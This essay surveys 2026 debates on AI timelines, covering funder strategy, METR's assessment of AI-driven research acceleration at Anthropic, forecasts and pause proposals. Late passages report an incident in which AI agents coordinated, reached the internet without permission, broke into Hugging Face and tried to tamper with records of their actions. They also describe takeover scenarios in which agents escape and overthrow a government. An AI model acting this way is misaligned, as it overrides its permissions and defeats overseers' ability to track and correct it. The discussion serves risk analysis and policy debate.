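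A funder could use those figures to divide its effort. If returns are logarithmic, each period should get a share proportional to its probability times its leverage. Suppose, for illustration, that work aimed at the current term has twice the leverage of work aimed at any other. The current term would then get 44% of the effort, the next 27%, the one after that 10%, and later years 19%. Under these assumptions, the funder should plan more than half of its work for later dates, even though short timelines have more leverage.

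Ord thought governments were doing too little about an early arrival, but that people who already worked on AI risk might be planning too heavily around one. A book takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, which would leave a book with about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that someone whose best option took five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. Founding an organisation or a research field takes about that long to pay off and needs money long before crunch time.

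One commenter on *Broad timelines* agreed that people should be uncertain but still wanted most of them to concentrate on short timelines. The commenter saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and argued that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if the date turns out to be late, while the reverse is less often true. This argument is persuasive for safety research but less so for a fund, which cannot recover money it has spent on a crunch time that does not come.

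### The dispute over waiting in 2026

In July 2026 MacAskill and Davidson made a stronger case for saving in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about unfinished research. They argued that markets have not priced in transformative AI, so philanthropists who expect it should also expect very high returns on their investments, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money. They thought donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers would make hiring easy. In the illustrative reserve, a tenfold return over the three years would raise the value of waiting from 80 to 600.

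The pair acknowledged that new donors might crowd out the old ones and that a donor's values might drift during a long wait. One remedy they discussed for drift was to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. They thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worried that philanthropists might need years of experience to learn how to spend huge sums, however much AI labour was available.

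Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied in August. Manifund runs an online platform for charitable grants, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner. According to its reply, an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought the right figure was closer to 30 to 50%.

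Its main argument is that a donor's impact depends on their share of all the money available. Somebody who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of the year's funding. If they wait until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' holdings will have grown tenfold too, because those donors are mostly invested in AI companies already. By then donors might be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion would be 1% of it. Money given then would have to be about fifty times as useful to make up for the smaller share.

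The factor of fifty depends heavily on how much new money arrives. Manifund assumed $100 billion a year at today's share prices. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports a lower estimate from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the new donors gave away a tenth of that each year, or roughly $40 billion, late money would have to be about twenty times as useful. The argument also fails if safety requires a fixed amount of work, because then the total matters rather than a donor's share of it.

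Manifund also objected that organisations need calendar time to learn what works and earn trust, and that people may have lost much of their influence by the time AI can run a foundation. Mowshowitz gave a harsher response, quoted in a forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argued that by the time donors spend the money, either people will be dead or will already have lost, or they will be winning and money will be plentiful.

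A participant in the same discussion attributed the disagreement to the two men's different goals. MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so he puts more weight on reaching the best of them than on preventing extinction. Much of the work toward those futures may be possible only once the intelligence explosion is under way. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a takeover by the first dangerous systems has no use for money that arrives afterwards.

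### What large funders did

Meanwhile, the largest funder of AI safety work was spending faster. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The announcement does not mention a reserve for crunch time. Its reasoning weighs against one, since it says that money organisations receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

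Other funders were expanding too. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of them best guesses, imply that the five largest funders would give about $1.7 billion in 2026, up from about $525 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which had given nothing to AI safety in 2025, accounted for $250 million of the expected total.

Coefficient Giving also removed some of the delay that Cotra had described. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It also gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution. It was encouraging grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and had a team planning for transformative AI within the next few years.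 These changes would make it easier to buy AI labour quickly, although spending a billion dollars would still take a hundred grants of $10 million.

Staff time remained the main limit. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that they rely on a tiny number of advisers to find projects for most of the money. A foundation that saves its money without training more advisers may have much more to spend in crunch time but the same few advisers.

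Many of the new donors cannot give yet because their wealth is in company shares that they can't easily sell, so in effect they already hold a reserve. *We need unhobbled donors* concludes that existing donors should give now, since nobody else can and giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. If the new money does arrive before crunch time, an older foundation has less reason to keep a large reserve of its own. But the new donors' wealth depends on the share prices of a few AI companies, so a slump would shrink the reserve that everyone else was counting on.

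## Autumn 2026: Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Money saved for crunch time is useful only if its holders notice when crunch time starts. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposed three signs that AI companies could report. They would publish their best benchmark scores on fixed dates, even if they had no new model to sell. They would also publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, and say whether they were making discoveries faster than before. By November 2026 there was some public evidence on each sign, nearly all of it about Anthropic.

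### The signs proposed in advance

The code figures had risen furthest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports Anthropic's announcement that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Neither figure shows whether engineers or AI review the code. If engineers still read every change, the company has handed over typing and some design, but it has handed over much more if AI also approves the changes.

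In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lowered its confidence in its estimate of how much AI was helping, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Some tests have no top score. In one, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. These gains are impressive, but the task is scored automatically, unlike most research decisions.

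Research productivity is the sign Cotra trusted most, and it has been the hardest to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some of their work with AI and some without, and found that AI slowed them down. Cotra told Wiblin that she did not expect this to remain true, but was glad somebody was collecting the data. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the trial had become unreliable because developers were holding back the tasks they expected AI to speed up, which would make the trial understate AI's benefit.

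The alternative is to ask people how much faster they feel. An Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, reported a median speed-up of two times among heavy users. A participant in a LessWrong discussion started by Wunan did not believe it, because the developers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic later gave a figure of four times for the Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if this were true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who did everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Its author thinks that very unlikely, but would adopt radically shorter timelines if it proved true.

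Anthropic had also defined a sign of its own, a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

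In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of this claim, which METR was allowed to read. The private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

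METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and had treated the company's staff survey as weak evidence. In its early November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

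### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up a leading developer. The equivalent of two and a half METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free to analyse the data.

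METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Accounts of the assessment differ on the comparison period. Cotra gives it as the previous twelve months, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the present pace with that of a year ago. METR used a longer period, from March 2024 to October 2025. The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference, and METR thought the company's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace for part of those nineteen months, progress would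 have to be more than twice METR's baseline to meet the threshold.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty, because it accounts only for doubt about each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

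METR therefore relied on more than the index for its overall judgement. Most of the team, though not all, thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because METR was unsure how far these gains carry over to open-ended work.

METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, in its subjective estimate, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

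The 80% is easy to misread. It is a share of the increase in speed and not of the research, and it does not mean that AI alone doubled the pace. If progress went from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the difference, then AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

This is presumably why Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the same finding as an increase of about 70%. On these figures the total is close to Anthropic's threshold of two, while AI's own contribution falls some way short. Cotra reads the policy as requiring a doubling of the total, plausibly attributable to AI, and concludes that Anthropic has already reached the threshold. If the policy requires AI to produce the whole doubling, Anthropic probably hasn't reached it.

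METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most consequential finding for anyone planning around crunch time, and it is one of the hardest for readers to check.

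Redacted evidence could point either way. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, the figure Cotra's plan depends on most.

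### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In a post the day after the assessment came out, she argued that a doubling of overall progress means researchers must be working much more than twice as fast.

First, the capability of a model depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of the software that uses it. Better software has the same effect as more chips, so the two multiply together and their growth rates add. Write s for the earlier growth rate of software efficiency and c for that of training compute. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, software efficiency has to grow

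(2(s + c) − c)/s = 2 + c/s

times as fast as before. If software used to supply half of the progress, the answer is 3, and if it supplied two-thirds, the answer is 2.5. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because neither the size of the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain. Using 1.72, AI's own contribution, in place of 2 gives about 2.1 to 2.4, near the lower end of her range.

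Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on the computing power they need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so doubling software progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.

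Finally, faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring more people and buying more chips used to be enough to offset this, but Anthropic's human workforce cannot suddenly grow much faster than before. AI therefore has to provide more and more help to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the help must be worth about ten times the labour, though substantially more or less would not surprise her.

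In her picture, it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes outside. That would produce more than a team of ten, whose members spend much of their time waiting for and explaining things to one another. The estimate struck her as so important because Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. It is also far beyond the fourfold gain that Redwood, in its essay, had thought would be alarming if true.

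The result is quite sensitive to the second step. If labour matters more than experiments, and software progress depends on labour to the power 0.7, the range of 4 to 9 falls to about 2.7 to 4.8. If experiments matter more, and the exponent is 0.3, the range rises to 10 to 39. Cotra calls her model very simple, and nobody outside the companies has good data for choosing the exponent.

Cotra found some support in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, since people voted by clicking emoji. The polls also measured something different from Cotra's estimate of 10. A researcher may report a 12-fold speedup because an afternoon's coding now takes twenty minutes, but still have to wait a week for a training run. The similarity of the two figures is therefore weaker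 support than it appears, especially since earlier polls of this kind had drawn justified suspicion. But the reported speedup has risen from 2 to 4 to 12 in successive reports, which is hard to dismiss as noise even if every number is too high.

### Six months, three months, six weeks

What made the post so alarming was its series of ever shorter doublings. The first six months comes from the past year, in which AI went from a modest effect on research to roughly doubling its speed. The same amount of progress would take half as long at the new pace, and half as long again after each further doubling:

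6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

Cotra calls this naive. It depends on each doubling of speed requiring no more progress than the last, which nobody has established. Suppose instead that each one requires r times as much. Progress is also twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes r/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the total is

6/(1 − r/2) = 12/(2 − r) months,

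provided that r is below 2.

| Progress each doubling needs, compared with the last | Next three doublings | Time until AI improves 16 times as fast as at the baseline | Total for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | About 14 months | 24 months |
| Twice as much | 6, 6 and 6 months | 18 months | No finite total |
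| Three times as much | 6, 9 and 13.5 months | 28.5 months | No finite total |

A modest change in an unmeasured quantity moves the end of the series from one year to two, and a slightly larger change leaves it with no end date, so the date is not very reliable. The figures in the middle column are more stable. Even if each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, AI would be improving sixteen times as fast as at the baseline within eighteen months. Showing that the series never converges would rule out infinite capability by a certain date, which Cotra did not expect anyway, but it would not rule out a crunch time of a year or two.

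Stronger objections apply to the individual steps. Ord allowed three months or more for training a frontier model, which is already longer than the third doubling in the series. The six-month estimate for the first doubling is also doubtful, because it depends on AI having caused the past year's acceleration, and METR thought other factors had played a large role at the start. If AI has only just become the main contributor, a single year is very little to base a trend on.

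Acceleration has also happened before without AI doing much of the research. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. By early 2026 this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Developers could increase spending on this very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets, so the post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The growth rate of Epoch's index had also roughly doubled in early 2024.

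Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Epoch fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can double the pace of progress once without leading to further doublings. METR's comparison period begins at about the time of that earlier increase, so the latest doubling comes on top of an already fast rate. This makes it more remarkable, but does not show that another will follow.

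Mythos Preview's jump in capability in April raised the same question. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another forum post, converted the model's score into a task length of about 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for a model released two months earlier. It also gave reasons to think the jump might be temporary, or that Anthropic's internal benchmarks had inflated it. METR's later data from newer unreleased models show continued fast growth, which counts against the jump being temporary.

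Commercial figures are also hard to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Anthropic's rising share of the total was enough to speed up combined growth, even with no change in either company's growth rate.

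### What AI could not yet do alone

Even if AI is worth ten times the labour of Anthropic's researchers, METR found that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers did describe "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

This is still compatible with a large speed-up. An AI that can carry out any experiment within an hour is enormously useful to somebody who knows which experiments to run, and may be of little use alone. The difficulty is with a figure as high as ten. Suppose that a share h of a researcher's time goes to work that AI does not speed up at all. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the researcher could not become more than

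1/h

times as fast. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires that at most a tenth of the time goes to such work. If choosing problems and judging results took up a fifth of the working week, the limit would be five. Going from ten to a hundred would mean cutting the share to 1%.

One answer is that quick, easy experiments partly replace judgement. The researcher who used to skip ideas that took two days to test no longer has to guess which are worth testing. Where the experiments also need little computing power, this could save much of the time once spent choosing between them. It helps less with large training runs, where a bad guess still wastes weeks and a great deal of money.

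### How forecasters responded

Some well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Others held views close to METR's before it published them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that he had reluctantly concluded from public information that there was at least a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*).

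Cotra considered METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026) changed his mind only slightly, as he explained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines. He was mainly surprised that others were surprised. He thought anyone who had to change their forecast a lot had made a mistake earlier.

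The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, had been moving its forecasts earlier all year. His median date for an AI that automates coding had been late 2029, and a quarterly update on the group's blog, AI Futures, had already brought it forward. On 10 November the group published an emergency post. According to Häggström, it now judged events to be several months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario, in which people irreversibly lose control of AI in late 2027. When that scenario appeared in April 2025, many readers found it frightening but thought its timeline was a little too fast.

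Shlegeris made the starkest forecast. He thought AI companies had about a one-in-three chance of building superintelligence within a year, and would more likely than not build it within three. He also expected such systems to take over if anyone built them. Following Cotra's reasoning, he started from the 70% increase, inferred that researchers were working perhaps ten times as fast, and put that number into models of AI development.

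Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own figures on how far it has automated its research. If the trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The second date is less certain than the first because such curves usually flatten near the top, where the hardest tasks remain.

The forecasts are less independent than they appear. Shlegeris referred readers to Cotra's post for an explanation of the modelling, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with that modelling and Kokotajlo for comments. They were also all responding to the same document, and most of its evidence was not public. If METR misread the redacted material, or if Cotra is wrong about how software progress depends on labour, several of these forecasts will be wrong together. Todd's figures come from the same company but do not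 use METR's estimate, so their rough agreement with the other forecasts is somewhat stronger evidence than the others' agreement with each other.

### Declarations, thresholds and delays

People had announced crunch time before, including Yudkowsky by 2021. In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought there was a good chance that it was starting, citing reasoning models, cheap Chinese systems, huge plans for data centres, the new US administration and a general shift towards short timelines. Häggström launched a newsletter called *Crunch Time for Humanity* on 7 November 2025, almost exactly a year before METR's assessment. In the spring of 2026, Labenz said that crunch time had arguably arrived.

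Nobody can yet say these announcements were wrong, and some may prove only a year or two early. But acting on them had downsides. The forum writer advised people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years. Someone who abandoned a two-year training programme on that advice would otherwise have almost finished it by December 2026, in time for it to be useful. The writer also expected companies to keep their best models to themselves, so that outsiders would know less and less about how far AI had come. A commenter later thought the following year's developments counted against many of the post's claims, because openly available models had moved closer to the best ones.

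The forum writer now looks more right than the commenter on this point. Mowshowitz observes that someone who plotted only public models could still argue that there had been one step up at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The scores of internal models make that argument hard to sustain. Cotra was therefore right to ask for benchmark results at fixed dates, and for a few months METR had something close to that, because it could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it instead of from its release.

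The autumn's evidence is better than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms. An outside organization measured a quantity that people had named in advance, while AI still depended on human researchers for its most important advances. But the measurement did not settle whether crunch time had begun, partly because people applied different tests. Häggström thinks it has. Under Cotra's definition, crunch time begins when AI automates all or nearly all of the research at the leading company, and METR found that this had not happened. Even by her own extrapolation, it is only close.

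Anthropic's threshold was meant to be sharper, but the dispute over it concerned very small differences. In August the company said publicly that the figure was "not yet" two. Its private estimate was just under two, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator, and the AECI estimate was 1.9. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, these results are indistinguishable. A rule that changes a company's obligations at exactly 2 needs either a much more precise measure or an agreement about who has the burden of proof. A company will act earlier if it must show that it is below the threshold than if it can wait for someone to show that it is above.

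Knowledge of the period was also uneven. Some people at Anthropic had seen all the evidence, a few at METR had seen much of it, and forecasters had a summary. Most of the public had seen at most a headline about AI developing twice as fast. Hadshar had distinguished a crunch time known to one company from one known to nearly everybody, and this case fell between the two. Other developers could see the conclusion, but there was no comparable outside estimate for them, so nobody could tell from METR's work whether Anthropic was unusual.

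The models that METR thought might already have crossed the early warning threshold existed by 15 July, but the public didn't learn of its judgement until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. That is reasonably quick for a careful investigation that included interviews and a negotiation over redactions. In Cotra's naive series, however, the second doubling takes about thirteen weeks and the third about six. If an evaluator took sixteen weeks again in that period, the company would be improving its models at least twice as fast by the time the public read the result.

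## Autumn 2026: Whether to act on the evidence now or wait

An outside measurement that takes sixteen weeks to reach the public is most useful to governments that already have plans for it. On 28 September, five weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Chan and colleagues asked governments to make such plans, warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 researchers signed the paper in a personal capacity. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

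### Preparations without a date

Besides reporting rules and auditors, Chan and colleagues suggested a limit on how fast AI capabilities grow, sealed-off networks for automated research, and the option of shutting down the riskiest experiments. They also suggested that governments run war games, write emergency plans, and tell one another in advance how they would respond if a rival started an intelligence explosion. Existing disclosure laws help little, because they either don't adequately cover the systems companies use internally or don't say which figures to report.

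The group called all this urgent but set no deadline, though their figures imply one. They tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months, and they say that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. Work on a safeguard that takes two years had to start by mid-2026, before the paper came out, to finish by mid-2028.

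Chan and colleagues argue that ordinary policymaking could not keep up with an intelligence explosion, so they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. This resembles the alarm Grace wanted, in which people would agree on precautions while things were calm. But Chan and colleagues leave the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. They name figures to watch without saying what level should trigger the measures, so governments could easily repeat the argument over whether Anthropic's speed-up was just below or above two.

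Their list is restrained for people who think human extinction is possible, partly because the evidence is weak. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates all imply that progress would accelerate after full automation, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval also includes values at which progress would fade. The group also worries that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except its favourite.

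In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes a similar recommendation for the United States from the research institute RAND. Because so much about the next phase is unknown, RAND wants the country to spend money now on keeping its options open, including technology for verifying agreements, expert regulators and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. These would be worth having whether crunch time came in 2027 or 2040, but somebody would still have to decide when to use the crisis plans.

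### The case for pausing first

Geoffrey Irving thinks the most important evidence will arrive too late for that decision. Formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment organisation funded by Coefficient Giving. In his Time essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and said that people's actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome. He did not mean the 50% to be precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he does not expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

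METR's assessment, a month later, only partly answers Irving. It gave the public useful evidence about how fast AI is improving while there was still time to act on it. But Irving's estimate also depends on what very capable AI systems will be motivated to do, which can't be learned from measuring how fast they improve.

Paul Christiano, who had defended the idea of a slow takeoff in 2018, also publicly supported a pause. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If it came that soon and world output then doubled within twelve months, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 definition.

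He thought an AI takeover within six to twelve months was a serious possibility, and put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. The risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) gives the risk from pressing ahead as 50%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, that figure must cover more than the next year, because Christiano gives superintelligence only a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time.

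*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) compares Christiano's scenario to a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In Christiano's scenario, far more capable agents take control of the company that built them, copy themselves elsewhere and eventually overthrow the government.

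His argument for pausing immediately is mostly about theft. A company that finds its models going out of control can slow down only if nobody can steal the models, or the methods for building them, and carry on. Stein-Perlman had treated lead time as something a company can use once, but on this argument a company with poor security may have none to use. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. He estimated that better security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

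That estimate makes his case urgent. If superintelligence may be less than a year away and the security repairs take up to a year, a company that pursues both at full speed could reach superintelligence before it finishes the repairs. Slowing the improvement of algorithms is the surest way to finish the repairs first.

Summaries of the proposal differ in scope. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms. They could still sell existing models and work on safety. Mowshowitz describes a pause until both security and alignment are ready. The narrower pause might end within a year, but nobody can say how long the broader one would last. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The companies hope AI will find a solution during the intelligence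 explosion, and Cotra's plan is based on the same hope.

Christiano did not know whether AI capable of overthrowing a government was three, six or twelve months away, and he considered it urgent to find out. He admitted that few people shared his view of a pause. METR's finding had influenced him, as had the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

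Christiano's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had been sceptical of pauses. When Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate halt to advanced AI development in September, Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that stopping could raise the risk of a takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Supporters of Christiano's narrow version of a pause can answer that question fairly well, because security engineers already know much of what they would do with the time. It is harder to answer for a general halt, especially if progress on alignment depends on studying better models.

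### Who would stop, and what it would cost

Irving wanted at least one company to pause before the others did. On 3 November he published *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay against unilateral pauses. In the pause Irving describes, a leading developer stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the people involved to alignment and product work. It resumes training if other developers do not pause in response. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing a definition with rivals.

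The alternative is for companies to promise to pause if everyone else does. Irving doesn't think they would find this easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do. He is probably right, but his own version also requires a company to judge when its rivals have failed to follow. The pause would also have to be short. If Cotra is right that the leaders will be about a month apart when crunch time begins, the company in front would lose its lead by waiting a month for the others.

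A compulsory pause raises different objections. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a halt to frontier training, and that Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur, said a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection applies much better to a permanent worldwide ban than to a few companies halting work on algorithms. It also becomes stronger as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model then needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. This is another reason to consider Christiano's version.

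In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks such downsides are tiny compared with those of failing to stop dangerous AI. She also doubts that a society that stopped would forget to start again if the technology is as good as its supporters believe. In 2021 she had told people to keep reading the evidence instead of acting as if an alarm had sounded. She wrote the new post five days after METR's assessment, but described it as a list of disagreements from recent months.

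### What a delay would have to achieve

In a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed on much of this but disagreed about pausing. Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could improve themselves very far with a fixed stock of chips and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed.

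The two men thought the difference between their probabilities was fairly small. They agreed that at either figure the situation was extreme enough that society needed a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a global treaty. They disagreed about how AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink humans would treat humans, and about how reassuring it is that present systems mostly seem nice.

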